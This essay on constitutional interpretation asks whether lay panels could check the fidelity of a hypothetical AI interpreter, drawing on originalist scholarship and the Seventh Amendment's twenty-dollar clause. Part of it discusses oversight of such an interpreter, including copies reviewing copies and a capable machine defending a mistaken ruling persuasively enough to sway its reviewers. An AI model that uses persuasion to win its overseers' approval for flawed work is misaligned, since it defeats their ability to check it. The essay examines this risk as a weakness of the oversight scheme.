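# Ordinary readers and the meaning of a constitution: what lay judgment shows about a machine interpreter's fidelity

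## What a lay verdict on a machine's ruling might show

A charter is a founding legal text meant to bind later generations, such as a national constitution. When people disagree about what a charter requires, someone with authority has to rule, and in most countries with a constitution that is a judge. A machine interpreter is an AI system with the same authority. Suppose a country appoints one, leaves the text of its charter fixed, and expects the machine to rule for generations. To avoid relying on the machine alone, the country summons panels of people without legal training, tells each panel what the machine decided and why, and asks whether the ruling is faithful to the charter. The panel's answer is a lay verdict.

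Fidelity is agreement between a ruling and the charter's meaning, but people have never settled which meaning counts. Originalist theories hold that adoption fixed the charter's meaning, which still binds whoever applies it. Living constitutionalism is the view that what a charter requires may properly change as society changes, without a formal amendment. Many originalists look for the original public meaning, which is what the text conveyed to the public at adoption, though they disagree about whether "the public" means lay readers.

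Lay verdicts owe their appeal to the idea of original public meaning. If a constitution means what ordinary readers took it to mean, then asking ordinary readers seems to be a way of checking a ruling against that meaning. Sceptics reply that a panel reports only acceptability, which is how willing people now are to approve or live with a ruling, whatever the text means. A government might have good reasons to want to know either, but a panel's answer of "yes, this is faithful" doesn't show whether its members are judging the text's meaning or the ruling's acceptability.

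### Why a machine, and why a panel

The arrangement is hypothetical, but *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes most of its components. The paper examines how artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human) would affect how long institutions last. It argues that such AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values without loss, and to run institutions that pursue those values for millions of years and plausibly trillions. The paper mostly addresses feasibility and only briefly discusses how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

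*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a written text records very little of what its writer thought. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have made of a moral dilemma that a new technology raises, because they recorded too few details of their views. A preserved AI system could hold much more. An institution's founders could talk with the system at length about how they want a concept handled in edge cases, then preserve it along with a mass of data about themselves, from which it could predict their answers to questions they never met. When an unclear case came up later, the institution would start a fresh copy, explain the situation and ask for a judgment. The paper calls such a copy a judge, and one rule it might have to interpret is "preserving democracy".

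Starting from scratch protects the judge from anything that might have altered its predecessors, but not from the effects of the case at hand. If the world has changed a great deal, the judge must learn many new facts before it can rule. Somebody must also decide how to summarise the situation, and different summaries may lead to different rulings. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that whether a change counts as drift or as a proper response to new information depends on the goal, and it proposes safeguards that are themselves AI systems. Several copies of the judge could receive the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. A less-informed copy could review a summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning and raise an alarm if that reasoning broke a rule the original was never willing to break. The paper concedes that it has no argument that identifies and excludes every possible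 source of drift. It also concedes that centralised interpretation creates a single point of failure, which an institution could probably counteract by keeping several interpreters.

There is a kind of error that no number of copies will catch. If the machine misread the charter on the day its makers finished it, every fresh copy will misread it in the same way, and the copies will agree with one another. Their agreement shows that the interpreter is stable. To find out whether it is right, someone has to compare its rulings with something that did not come out of the machine, and the people whom the charter binds are an obvious candidate. (The panel's job is only to review rulings. It has no power to amend the charter, as voters might.)

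A lay panel resembles the less-informed copy, since its members also hear a summary and say whether something has gone wrong. But a panel summoned two centuries after the founding has only its own understanding of the text, while a copy preserved from the founding still has the founding understanding, assuming its makers got that right.

### Whose view, and a view of what

First readers are the people who read or heard the charter at adoption. Present readers are the people alive when a ruling comes up for review. Every panel consists of present readers, so a lay verdict records their view. But someone who calls a ruling faithful may be reporting an understanding of the text or approval of the result, and people do not always know which they are doing. Together, the two distinctions give four things a verdict might in principle record: first readers' understanding, first readers' approval,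 present readers' understanding, and present readers' approval.

| | Understanding of the text | Approval of the result |
|---|---|---|
| **First readers** | What people at adoption took the words to require. Those who treat a lay verdict as evidence of original meaning want to learn this. | Whether people at adoption liked the result, or would have liked it. |
| **Present readers** | What people now take the words to require. A panel supplies this if its members answer the question they hear. | Acceptability. Sceptics hold that a lay verdict records this and nothing more. |

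An originalist who wants to use a lay verdict as evidence of fidelity must assume both that the panellists are reporting how they read the text and that they read it much as its first readers did. A sceptic can attack the first assumption by showing that panellists vote for results they like. Even if they vote only on the words, the argument fails if the words have changed their meaning since the text was written. A living constitutionalist may not need the second assumption, since on that view the understanding of present readers can matter in its own right.

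The top right-hand cell is easy to overlook because we can't survey readers from the founding era. It matters because they too could understand a provision without approving of it. When Americans argued over whether to guarantee juries in civil cases, Alexander Hamilton worried that changes in society might make another way of deciding property disputes preferable, as Hamburger recounts in *The Value of Jury Rights* (2025). The guarantee went into the Constitution anyway. A reader who shared Hamilton's worry could have understood that the text required a jury and still thought the requirement was a mistake.

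### Twenty dollars

The guarantee is the Seventh Amendment, which the states ratified on 15 December 1791, according to the Reagan Library. It preserves the right to a jury in suits at common law (broadly, ordinary lawsuits for money) "where the value in controversy shall exceed twenty dollars", a figure that has not been amended since.

Suppose a plaintiff today sues for 25 dollars and asks for a jury. In Ruling A, the machine grants one because 25 is more than 20. In Ruling B, the machine refuses because the "dollars" of 1791 were silver coins, and twenty of them are worth far more than 25 of today's dollars.

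The history behind Ruling B is good. In 1791 the word almost certainly referred to the Spanish silver dollar, which scholars put at 416 grains. Congress tied the new American dollar to that coin in the Coinage Act of April 1792, less than four months after ratification, and gave it 416 grains of standard silver. Standard silver is an alloy, and only 371.25 of those grains were pure. A troy ounce, the unit in which dealers quote the metal, is 480 grains. The sum then runs as follows:

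20 coins × 371.25 grains = 7,425 grains of pure silver

7,425 ÷ 480 = about 15.47 troy ounces

Kitco's *Gold and silver rally as weak services hiring offsets resilient U.S. growth* (2026) put silver near $45.81 an ounce on 3 December 2026, which makes the threshold about $709. Someone who prices all 416 grains as pure silver gets about $794. A claim for 25 dollars is far below both figures. The two rulings rest on the same threshold only when silver costs about $1.29 an ounce, the price at which one coin contains a dollar's worth of silver.

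The threshold also changes with the price of silver. Silver stood at $114.59 on 28 January 2026, its high for the year as of December, according to The Rio Times' *Gold Rises 0.50% to US$3,638 as Silver Slips* (2026). At that price, twenty coins held about $1,773 worth of metal. A plaintiff with a $1,000 claim would have had no right to a jury in January but would have had one in December, although the law had not changed. One may reasonably doubt that the first readers thought they were tying jury trial to the metal market. Other ways of updating the sum give thresholds from a little under $400 to about $7,000. Choosing among them is a matter of application, the step from what a text means to what it requires in a particular case. The choice doesn't affect a $25 claim, which falls short under all of them.

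Ruling A also has a historical defence. *The Twenty Dollars Clause*, a 2005 note in the *Harvard Law Review* that Hamburger cites, argued that the drafters knew about inflation, so their failure to provide for it should be respected as an informed decision. On that argument, they chose a threshold whose real value would fall as money lost value. But the note takes "dollar" to mean the modern paper dollar. If the word meant a coin with a known weight of silver, the argument is much weaker, because a later paper currency's loss of value does not change how much silver twenty coins contained.

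Suppose, then, that Ruling B is the faithful one by originalist standards. Present-day readers who go by the words alone will presumably favour Ruling A, because they handle dollars every week and nothing in the sentence shows that the word once named something else. Linguists and lawyers call a change over time in the conventional meaning of a word or phrase linguistic drift, and it is especially easy to miss when the old word is still in daily use. A panel of careful, honest readers could therefore reject the faithful ruling.

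The same panel might equally well endorse the ruling for a reason unrelated to silver, which is that a jury for 25 dollars seems absurd. Hamburger quotes a 2009 editorial in *Judicature*, a journal about the courts, that called a jury trial the most expensive thing that happens in a courtroom. He argues that the cost objection fails. Twenty dollars is the minimum for the right and was never a measure of when juries are efficient, and a right to ask for a jury burdens the courts less than people suppose, because most civil cases settle. But a panellist may know none of this and mark the refusal as faithful because she thinks the country cannot possibly owe anyone a jury over 25 dollars. She would then have endorsed the ruling that fits the original meaning without considering that meaning.

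People can dislike what a text requires without pretending that it requires something else. In Law & Liberty's *Amending the Seventh Amendment*, a writer who doubts that the civil jury is worth having still says the remedy was to amend the text. He argues that if judges had not relaxed the right over the years, its problems would have become plain and a consensus for amendment could have formed. But he writes about constitutional law, and it would be rash to assume that a panel of ordinary readers would read the text as impartially.

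If the plaintiff instead claims 800 dollars and the machine again refuses a jury, the refusal is unfaithful on the silver reading, because 800 dollars is above the threshold at the December silver price. The panellist who minds the cost will probably still call it faithful, because 800 dollars still looks too small to justify the cost of a jury. A panellist who takes "dollars" to mean today's dollars will call it unfaithful, as he did when the claim was for 25. Each panellist gives the same answer to both refusals, although only the refusal of the 25-dollar claim is faithful on the silver reading.

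The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a verdict supports the claim that a ruling is faithful. It is how many times more probable the verdict is if the ruling is faithful than if it is not. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of every 100 panellists object to the cost and 40 read the word in its present sense. Then 60 endorse the faithful refusal at 25 dollars and 60 endorse the unfaithful one at 800. The ratio is 60 to 60, or 1, so the verdict is no evidence either way, however large the majority. If ten of every 100 knew about the coins and voted accordingly, with the rest split as before, 64 would endorse the faithful refusal and 54 the unfaithful one, and the ratio would rise to about 1.2.

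## The argument from original public meaning to lay judgment

The twenty-dollar case rested on the assumption that the meaning of "dollars" in 1791 decides whether a ruling today is faithful. Originalists have to defend that assumption, and the law professor Lawrence Solum (2015) does so in *The Fixation Thesis* with the example of an old letter. Suppose the letter was written in the thirteenth century and mentions a deer. In Middle English the word covered animals of any kind, so the writer may have had a cow or a pig in mind, and a reader who assumes the modern meaning has made a factual mistake. Nobody would defend the mistake by saying that English has since changed. Context matters too, because the same sentence might mean one thing from a baron preparing for war and another from a bishop preparing for a conclave.

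Solum holds that a constitution works in the same way. Under his Fixation Thesis, the meaning of each provision became fixed when it was framed and ratified. People's beliefs about that meaning can still be wrong, and they can change. To take an invented example, if a cook discovers that an eighteenth-century recipe used "kale" for what we now call radishes, she corrects her belief about the recipe, but the recipe's meaning stays the same. A panel's verdict is also a belief about a text, so on this view even a unanimous panel can be mistaken.

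Solum's thesis concerns communicative content, the set of concepts and propositions that a text conveys through its words, grammar and context. Lawyers also use "meaning" in other senses. A lawyer who asks what the First Amendment means for her client's defamation suit wants to know its consequences in a particular case. If she asks what the drafters meant to accomplish, she wants to know its purpose. Under the thesis, the clause's communicative content stays fixed, but courts have to apply it to facts that nobody foresaw. Solum is therefore not committed to the odd view that someone in 1791 had already settled whether the freedom of the press covers the internet.

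Legal content is whatever courts and other authorities treat the text as requiring. When a court reads a statute more narrowly than its plain words suggest to avoid striking it down, it narrows the legal content without changing the communicative content. A machine interpreter's rulings would also create legal content, because the machine has authority, but they could not alter what the charter had communicated. Without that distinction, an interpreter with final authority could never be unfaithful, and a panel would have nothing to check.

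Fixation alone does not oblige judges to follow the original meaning. A judge could agree that the "dollars" of 1791 were silver coins and still apply the text to paper ones. Originalists therefore add the Constraint Principle, which holds that the original meaning ought to bind constitutional practice. Solum offers a minimum version, "constraint as consistency," that he thinks all or almost all originalists could accept. It requires that legal doctrines and decisions in particular cases not contradict what the text communicates, and that everything the text communicates have some effect in the law.

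Solum (2019), in *The Constraint Principle*, defends the principle by appeal to the rule of law and legitimacy. He argues that judges whom the text does not constrain may become tyrannical and may make the law less predictable and the courts more political, and that constraint better serves democratic legitimacy and transparency. A country might worry more about these dangers with a machine that will rule for generations. Solum (2013), discussing Jack Balkin's *Living Originalism*, describes how early originalists answered critics who doubted that outside checks on the Supreme Court were strong enough. They replied that the Court could bind itself by deciding cases according to the original meaning or the original intentions. A machine's makers could build it to do the same, but the public would have to trust that it was doing so.

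Living constitutionalists mostly attack constraint rather than fixation. Philip Bobbitt, for example, lists six kinds of constitutional argument: text, history, structure, precedent, the ethos of American society, and prudence. Someone who uses such a list can agree that the text's meaning has never changed and still let a strong argument of another kind override it. For her, lay judgment about meaning would bear on only one of several considerations. Solum also sketches an attack on fixation, loosely modelled on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, which starts from the word "cruel" in the ban on cruel and unusual punishments. People have rival conceptions of cruelty and these change over time, so perhaps the meaning changes with them. An originalist can answer that the clause has always forbidden cruel punishments, and that only opinions about which punishments are cruel have changed.

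### A text written for the public

Fixation and constraint leave open whose understanding counts. Solum recounts that the originalists of the 1970s and early 1980s looked mainly to the framers' intentions. Critics replied that nobody could easily establish the intentions of a whole convention, let alone of the larger bodies that ratified its work. In 1986 Antonin Scalia, who joined the Supreme Court later that year, urged originalists to speak of original meaning instead of original intent.

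*The Public Meaning Thesis* (Solum, 2020) identifies the original meaning with the content that the text communicated, or made accessible, to the public when it was framed and ratified. "The public" means people who were competent speakers of the text's language at that time, in the place where the text has legal force. To show that the United States Constitution was addressed to such people, Solum considers four possible audiences: the members of the Philadelphia Convention, which drafted it in 1787; the members of the state ratifying conventions; lawyers and judges; and the public at large. A text that only the Philadelphia delegates could understand would have been useless to the people who had to ratify it and run the new government. The ratifying conventions are also too narrow an audience, because voters had to choose their members.

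The Constitution opens with "We the People of the United States", and Solum's best evidence is how the text reached those people. Voters elected the delegates to the ratifying conventions, and in Connecticut they debated the text at the town meetings where the delegates were chosen. According to the historian Pauline Maier, whom Solum cites, printers had issued as many as two hundred separate printings before the end of 1787. Newspapers and pamphlets carried the text around the country, supporters and opponents published essays about it, and people argued over it in taverns and coffee houses. Translators put the draft into German and Dutch.

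The Convention's secrecy indirectly supports the same conclusion. The delegates met behind closed doors, and James Madison's notes of their debates did not appear until 1840, so most people who took part in ratification knew very little about what the drafters had said to one another. Drafters who wanted these readers to understand them had to rely on ordinary words and facts that everybody knew.

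Lawyers and judges are the only serious alternative to the public as the Constitution's audience, since the text contains technical terms such as "bill of attainder" and "letters of marque and reprisal". Solum replies that a writer can use such terms for a general audience if the audience can find out what they mean. A farmer in western Massachusetts who wondered about letters of marque, which licensed private ships to seize enemy vessels, could ask a lawyer or a sea captain. Some of the Philadelphia delegates, including George Washington and Benjamin Franklin, had no legal training. But *What Is Original Public Meaning* (2024) argues that the label "public" was first used to distinguish what a text expresses from what its framers secretly intended, which leaves room for meanings that only lawyers knew.

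Solum also quotes a long line of judges, but they are weaker evidence. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned in 1819 that the public would probably never understand a constitution as detailed as a legal code, and Justice Joseph Story wrote in 1833 that the people read their constitutions with the help of common sense. These lawyers were writing thirty years or more after ratification, and their remarks mainly show how they thought judges should read the text. The printings and the elections are better evidence because they date from the ratification itself. So does a remark by an opponent who signed himself Brutus, who expected in January 1788 that courts would go by the "ordinary and popular use" of words. Even this evidence shows only whom the drafters addressed, and those people may not have understood everything they read. Solum concedes that relatively few citizens may have understood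 the more technical provisions, but his thesis requires only that the others could have found out what they meant.

In *District of Columbia v. Heller*, a case about the right to keep and bear arms, the Supreme Court (2008) followed the principle that the Constitution "was written to be understood by the voters". It added that the normal meaning of the words excludes secret or technical meanings that ordinary citizens of the founding generation would not have known. Solum's *Semantic Originalism* begins from the same principle, but his public is broader than the Court's "voters" because it includes every competent speaker of the language, whether or not they could vote.

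The sentence about voters comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. Sprague* (1931), a Prohibition case. A trial court had dismissed charges of transporting and possessing liquor because it held that the Eighteenth Amendment had never become part of the Constitution. State legislatures had ratified the amendment, and the defendants argued that a grant of new federal power over individuals needed the approval of popular conventions. The Supreme Court disagreed because Article V lets Congress choose between legislatures and conventions, and the justices refused to read into it a limit it does not contain. They invoked the voters' understanding to reject an argument that the people should have had a more direct say. Their principle is a rule for how judges should read, and it gives voters no part in checking whether the judges have read correctly.

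### Five premises

Thomas Cooley, whose nineteenth-century treatise Solum quotes, described a constitution as a chart on which everyone, learned or unlearned, may be able to trace the leading principles of government. He was discussing the constitutions of the American states. Someone who can trace the principles can presumably see when a ruling departs from them.

Something like this has happened without a panel. Volokh (2010), in *Textualism and District of Columbia v. Heller*, recalls a period when courts and scholars paid little attention to the text of the Second Amendment. The people who kept making textual arguments had read the amendment themselves and thought it meant something different from what many courts had said.

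To get from original public meaning to a lay panel, however, takes five premises:

1. The charter binds by its meaning at adoption.
2. That meaning is what ordinary readers understood.
3. Present readers can recover it.
4. Their verdict reports a reading of the text applied to the ruling, and not approval of the result.
5. Neither the interpreter nor a shared error produces their agreement.

If all five are true, a panel's agreement that a ruling is faithful is good evidence that it is.

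The theory supplies only the first two premises. Premise 1 combines fixation with constraint. Premise 2 slightly strengthens the Public Meaning Thesis, since Solum requires only that ordinary readers could have worked out the meaning, with help if necessary. The other three premises extend the theory, because they concern people alive now and the theory covers only what a text communicated in the 1780s.

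Someone could accept the whole theory and still reject lay panels. If the original meaning is a fact about how people used English in the eighteenth century, the obvious person to ask is a historian or linguist who has read a great deal of eighteenth-century English. The first readers were mostly laypeople, but that doesn't make laypeople today the best judges of what those readers understood. Solum observes that citizens needed to know the Constitution to serve as voters and jurors, but those duties require much less knowledge of it than correcting an interpreter does.

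An originalist can support premise 3 by pointing out that the framers were writing for later generations as well as their own. Solum thinks they could reasonably have expected knowledge of the drafting to fade, which gave them another reason to use plain words. But plain words change meaning too, as "deer" did, and Solum himself warns that readers of an old text must allow for this.

A country could commission a translation of the charter into present-day English before each panel met. Solum regards modernising archaic language as much like translating the Constitution into Dutch, because in both cases new words can express the old propositions. But the translator would then have done the interpreting. Panellists could say whether the ruling fits the translation, but they might have no way of finding out if the translation is wrong.

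Without premise 4, a panel could understand the charter perfectly and still vote for whatever it liked. Solum remarks that constitutional theorists can see where a theory will lead on the issues they care about, and find themselves striving for conclusions that support their preferences. There is no obvious reason to expect better of a panel. The readers whom Volokh describes may have been right about the Second Amendment, but their disagreement with the courts does not show whether they were persuaded by the words or by the result. The premise also requires panellists to apply their reading correctly, since someone may know that "dollars" meant silver coins and still get the sum wrong.

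Premise 5 is about where agreement comes from. Twelve people who read a text separately and reach the same conclusion provide better evidence than one person does. If all twelve have just heard the machine's explanation of its own ruling, they may agree because the explanation was persuasive, and a capable machine might defend a mistaken ruling as persuasively as a sound one. In that case, agreement is equally likely whether the ruling is sound or mistaken, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many people agree.

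Panellists can share an error that the machine did not cause. If every school in the country has taught the same wrong reading of a clause, the panellists will bring that reading with them. And if the machine translates the charter into modern English, premises 3 and 5 are in tension, because the translation that lets panellists understand the charter also gives all of them the machine's reading of it.

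### Where the text leaves the answer open

Even if all five premises hold, they support a lay verdict only on some rulings. People often use "interpretation" for two activities that Solum separates. He uses the word only for finding out what the text communicates. He uses "construction" for deciding what legal effect the text should have, both in general doctrines and in particular cases, so construction includes application. The Supreme Court wrote in 1931 that a clear intention leaves no room for construction, but Solum uses the word more broadly, for any act of giving the text legal effect, however clear the text is.

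An interpretation is true or false, though there may be too little evidence to show which. A construction rests on reasons about what people ought to do. Solum's example is the rule that each state has two senators. The meaning of "two" is clear, but it doesn't explain why the country should seat two senators from each state. That requires a further reason, such as that the people adopted the text and officials therefore have a duty to follow it.

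Lay readers have a claim to be heard on interpretation because words get their meaning largely from how speakers of the language use them. A charter's first readers spoke its language, so their understanding of it is some of the best possible evidence of its communicative content. If premise 3 holds, present readers can provide the same evidence indirectly. But speaking English does not make anyone an authority on what a court should do when the meaning of the text does not settle the case.

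Many originalists hold that the original meaning of the text sometimes does not settle a case. A word may be vague, with borderline cases, or it may have two senses that the context cannot separate. A text may also contain gaps or contradictions. For example, the Constitution distinguishes legislative power from executive power, and there are clear cases of each. Solum suggests, without committing himself, that a President's order suspending the deportation of young people who came to the country as children might be a borderline case, not clearly an exercise of either power. He calls such areas "construction zones". To decide a case in one, a judge needs some further principle, such as deferring to elected officials or aiming for justice.

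Originalists dispute how large these zones are and whether they exist at all. Gary Lawson and Michael Paulsen think that default rules could contain or eliminate them, such as a rule that judges defer to the political branches whenever the text gives no clear answer. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport suggest that returning to the original methods of interpretation could remove the need for construction. If they are right, more questions have a true answer for a panel to find. But a panellist would have to know those rules or methods to find it, and ordinary competence in English doesn't provide that knowledge.

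Suppose the plaintiff in the jury case claims $1,000, and everyone agrees that "twenty dollars" meant twenty silver coins. At the December silver price the threshold is about $709, so she gets her jury. Other ways of updating the sum put the threshold as high as $7,000, which would deny her one. If nothing the text communicated in 1791 favours one method over another, a ruling for her and a ruling against her are equally consistent with it. Even if ninety panellists in a hundred call the ruling against her faithful, their number cannot be evidence that it fits the communicative content better, because neither ruling does. The panellists may have good reasons for their preference, and a country might decide to leave such choices to ordinary people. That would be a decision about who should govern, and it would need a defence that did not depend on how anyone read the text in 1791.

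A panel can still notice when a ruling falls outside a construction zone. Constraint as consistency rules out any construction that contradicts the text. If the machine refused a jury to someone claiming a million dollars, the refusal would be unfaithful on every one of those methods, and panellists could say so without knowing the price of silver. Endorsements are harder to use. One panellist may call a ruling faithful because she thinks the text requires it, while another may do so because he thinks the text permits it along with several alternatives. Both have answered yes, but only her answer counts against a different ruling.

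## Whose understanding fixed the meaning

The Constitution forbids "ex post facto" laws, which apply to acts committed before the law existed. At the Philadelphia Convention, James Madison assumed that the phrase covered both civil and criminal laws. Another delegate, John Dickinson, looked it up in Blackstone, the leading legal treatise of the day, and concluded that it covered only criminal laws. George Mason still argued for the broader, ordinary sense at Virginia's ratifying convention, where the lawyer Edmund Randolph immediately contradicted him. In 1798 the Supreme Court adopted the narrower sense in *Calder v. Bull*.

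Premise 2 of the argument for lay panels is that a charter's original meaning is what ordinary readers understood. On that premise Mason had the better case, and the courts have probably misread the clause for more than two centuries. If the premise is false, ordinary readers could report their understanding honestly and still get the original meaning wrong. Changes in the language since 1788 are a separate difficulty. Even if a country could avoid it by summoning a panel of first readers, it is not obvious that they would be the right people to ask.

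### The language of the law

In *What Is Original Public Meaning*, John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport use the ex post facto clause to argue that the drafters wrote the Constitution in the language of the law, so its original meaning is its legal meaning. They see no conflict with the word "public", which originally ruled out only secret intentions. The small print of an insurance policy is public in this sense even if hardly any policyholder can understand it. Gary Lawson, probably the first scholar to use the full phrase "original public meaning", used it in this sense in 1992. McGinnis and Rappaport say Solum was the first to give the phrase a lay sense in an article, in 2008.

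McGinnis and Rappaport describe the language of the law as all of ordinary English plus a technical vocabulary and some rules for reading. They therefore don't claim that every word in the Constitution has a special legal sense. When a word has both an ordinary and a legal sense, they let the context decide which applies, and they leave open whether a reader should presume either one at the start.

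Most of their evidence comes from the Constitution itself. They count more than 100 uses of terms with a legal meaning, and nearly 250 if they include possible cases such as "natural born Citizen". They also point to the end of the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law binding on state judges, "any Thing in the Constitution or Laws of any State to the Contrary notwithstanding". The legal scholar Caleb Nelson found a purpose for this seemingly redundant phrase. Common-law courts disliked concluding that a new statute had silently repealed an older one, so they tried to harmonise the two. State judges who followed that rule might have bent federal statutes to fit state ones. Legislators could switch the rule off by including a "notwithstanding" clause, which courts followed.

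McGinnis and Rappaport report Solum's response that ordinary people can understand the phrase. No doubt they can, but that does not explain why the drafters included it. The clause is good evidence that the drafters expected lawyers' rules to apply to the text. It is weaker evidence about the meaning of any particular word, because a drafter who expects lawyers to apply their rules may still use an everyday word in its ordinary sense.

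The Eighth Amendment's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" shows how much can depend on one such word. In ordinary English, "unusual" doesn't settle how rare a punishment has to be, or whether past practice counts as well as present. In the legal English of the time, according to research by John Stinneford on which McGinnis and Rappaport rely, it meant contrary to long-settled practice. The two senses can lead to opposite results. If nearly every state adopted a harsh new punishment within five years, it would not be rare, but it would still be contrary to long-settled practice.

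Suppose the machine strikes down that punishment, which everyone agrees is cruel. Suppose also that 80 of every 100 panellists judge whether it is unusual by how common it is, and 20 know the legal sense (these figures are invented). If the legal sense is the original meaning, the ruling is faithful and 20 endorse it. A ruling that upheld the punishment would have been unfaithful, and 80 would have endorsed it. The likelihood ratio of a single endorsement is therefore 20 to 80, or 0.25, so an endorsement is evidence against fidelity. If the ordinary sense is the original meaning, the same answers give a ratio of 80 to 20, or 4. The panel's answers cannot show which ratio applies. Someone has to find out by other means whether "unusual" was a legal term or an ordinary word, and McGinnis and Rappaport cite an eighty-page article devoted almost entirely to that question.

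A more recent dispute concerns the phrase "officer of the United States". Section Three of the Fourteenth Amendment disqualifies some people from office, and one question in the litigation over Donald Trump's candidacy was whether a President is such an officer. William Baude and Michael Stokes Paulsen think it implausible, on a lay reading, to exclude the President. Josh Blackman and Seth Tillman argue that earlier legal documents used the phrase in a technical sense, which would exclude elected officials. McGinnis and Rappaport do not side with Blackman and Tillman, and they note that Baude and Paulsen have answers even if the technical sense governs. The Supreme Court decided the case on other grounds. Lay readers would probably agree with one another about what the phrase means, but their agreement would not settle the dispute, because the dispute is about whether the phrase was technical.

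Solum's strongest evidence for a lay audience was the public campaign over ratification. McGinnis and Rappaport answer that the Constitution had at least two audiences, the voters and the officials who would apply it. They compare this to a medical specialist speaking over a loudspeaker to both a patient and the patient's own doctor. The specialist may use technical terms the patient cannot follow, because the doctor needs them and can explain them afterwards. Voters needed only the broad outlines of the plan to choose delegates to the ratifying conventions, while officials needed precise terms to carry it out without too much discretion.

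One may object that voters who grasped only the outlines can hardly have authorised the details. McGinnis and Rappaport reply that people often sign wills in language that only their lawyers understand, and would lose the benefits of legal language if they were denied it. The comparison explains how a technical document can bind someone who doesn't fully understand it, but it also implies that the signer is a poor guide to what the document means. Nor would anyone try to settle a dispute over "bequeath" by asking the testator's neighbours how they used the word.

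### Asking a lawyer

Solum's Massachusetts farmer, who could ask a lawyer about letters of marque, illustrates what Solum calls the division of linguistic labour. People use many words they only half understand and rely on others for the rest. A patient can tell her employer that she has arthritis while leaving a doctor to say exactly what counts as arthritis.

Solum acknowledges that the two sides agree on a good deal. Both give an openly technical term such as "bill of attainder" its legal meaning, and neither gives any authority to what the framers kept secret. They disagree about words that do not look technical, such as "recess" or "good behavior". A farmer who read the word "recess" had no reason to think he needed a lawyer to understand it. McGinnis and Rappaport report that Solum would therefore give such words only their lay meanings. He suggests that if the drafters had a legal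 sense in mind, they may have made a mistake or meant to mislead. He also concedes that the text may have failed to communicate what it meant by a "direct tax".

McGinnis and Rappaport find this hard to accept, given how many such words the text contains. They know of nobody in the founding era or since who held that a word with both an ordinary and a legal sense should never be read in its legal sense. Joseph Story, for example, presumed that words had their lay meaning but accepted the legal meaning when the context was legal. They add that a reader who has met several terms he cannot understand knows he is reading a legal document, and so has reason to ask whether the plain-looking words have legal meanings too.

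In *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2023) investigated whether ordinary readers react like this. Their five studies had 4,365 American participants in all. The first found that people credit legal experts with special knowledge of what legal terms mean and also defer to the experts' interpretations. The second found deference about technical meanings, and the third found that deferring was compatible with competence, so deference need not be a sign of ignorance. The fourth tested the courts' presumption that words in a law have their ordinary meanings, and the fifth examined how people learn about the law.

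The participants considered both whether a term appeared in a law and whether the term itself was ordinary or legal. They regularly took terms in laws to have technical meanings. In *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, Tobia and colleagues conclude that a judge who wants to be faithful to ordinary people cannot always give the terms in a law their ordinary meanings, and they propose a presumption of legal meaning instead.

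This is awkward for Solum's limit on the division of labour. He keeps "recess" to its lay sense because, he argues, lay readers would not have known to ask whether it had a technical one. But if readers expect technical meanings because they are reading a law, they would have known to ask, and Solum's premises would lead to something close to McGinnis and Rappaport's conclusion. That inference is not safe, though, because the participants were present-day Americans, who live among far more legislation than a farmer in 1788 did and may have learned from it to expect technical meanings. They also responded to the type of term, so a reader might ask about "tribunal" but not about "unusual".

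Judges have trouble with the distinction too. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about computer access, Justice Amy Coney Barrett treated "access" as a technical term, while Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with two colleagues, used its ordinary meaning and reached the opposite result. All of them were textualists, who hold that judges should follow what the words of a law convey. Tobia and colleagues also examined more than 500 Supreme Court opinions that cited a legal dictionary and found that textualists and others regularly relied on technical definitions while claiming to give words their ordinary meaning.

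A reader can know that a word is technical without knowing what it means. A participant who says that lawyers decide what "unusual" means has given a sensible answer but has not interpreted the Eighth Amendment. So a panel that is faithful to ordinary understanding may have to ask a lawyer what such words mean, as ordinary readers do.

When a panel relies on one legal adviser for the original meaning, its verdict is no stronger as evidence than the adviser's opinion. Suppose the adviser is right four times in five, and every panellist accepts what he says and applies it correctly. The panel will then call a faithful ruling faithful 80 per cent of the time and an unfaithful one faithful 20 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4 whatever the panel's size, because all the members are repeating one opinion.

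Panellists would contribute more if they heard two advisers who disagreed. They would then have to judge which explanation fitted the rest of the sentence and the facts of the case, which people without legal training may be able to do reasonably well. But their verdict would also depend on which adviser was more persuasive.

### When the first readers disagreed

The dispute between lay and legal meaning assumes that each group of readers had a single understanding to report. Fallon (2021) doubts this in *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning*. He accepts that constitutional provisions have minimal public meanings, which follow from language and logic or which nobody disputes, such as that "two Senators" means exactly two. Beyond that minimum, members of the founding generation often disagreed about what provisions meant. There are historical facts about who said and believed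 what, but Fallon denies that there is any further fact that deserves to be called the original public meaning.

Fallon's objection would hold even if historians could recover the beliefs of everybody who read the Constitution in 1788. They would then know who agreed with whom, and on his view they would have nothing left to discover. Originalists who offer further evidence have "no adequate account" of what it is evidence of. The objection applies equally to a panel of first readers. A vote of 60 to 40 would accurately record their disagreement, but it would not show that the 40 were mistaken.

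Fallon traces the problem to a comparison between constitutions and conversation. A friend who suggests meeting "at our usual spot at the usual time" is understood because her listener knows who she is and what they have done before. Fallon argues that originalists assume readers worked out the Constitution's meaning in much the same way. But its provisions often had several authors, some of them unknown, who may have wanted to convey different things and assumed different things about their readers. Without a single speaker, readers cannot work out what the words leave unsaid by asking what that speaker must have had in mind.

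The controversy over the first Bank of the United States, in February 1791, is a good test because it came less than three years after ratification. Congress had the power to make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers, and people disagreed about how strictly to read "necessary". Randolph, by then Attorney General, thought the federal Constitution should be read more strictly than a state constitution, because it was easier to go wrong in defining limited powers than general ones. Alexander Hamilton replied that powers over finance, trade and defence should be read liberally for the public good. In Congress, Madison set out five rules of interpretation and concluded that the Bank was unconstitutional. Elbridge Gerry objected that Madison had made the rules up for the occasion.

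McGinnis and Rappaport cite this controversy to show that everyone expected legal rules to govern the text, and it does show that. But the participants, some of whom had helped to write the document, disagreed about what the rules were, so the episode supports Fallon at least as well. If Hamilton and Randolph could not agree about "necessary", it is hard to see how a panel of less expert readers could have shared a single understanding of it.

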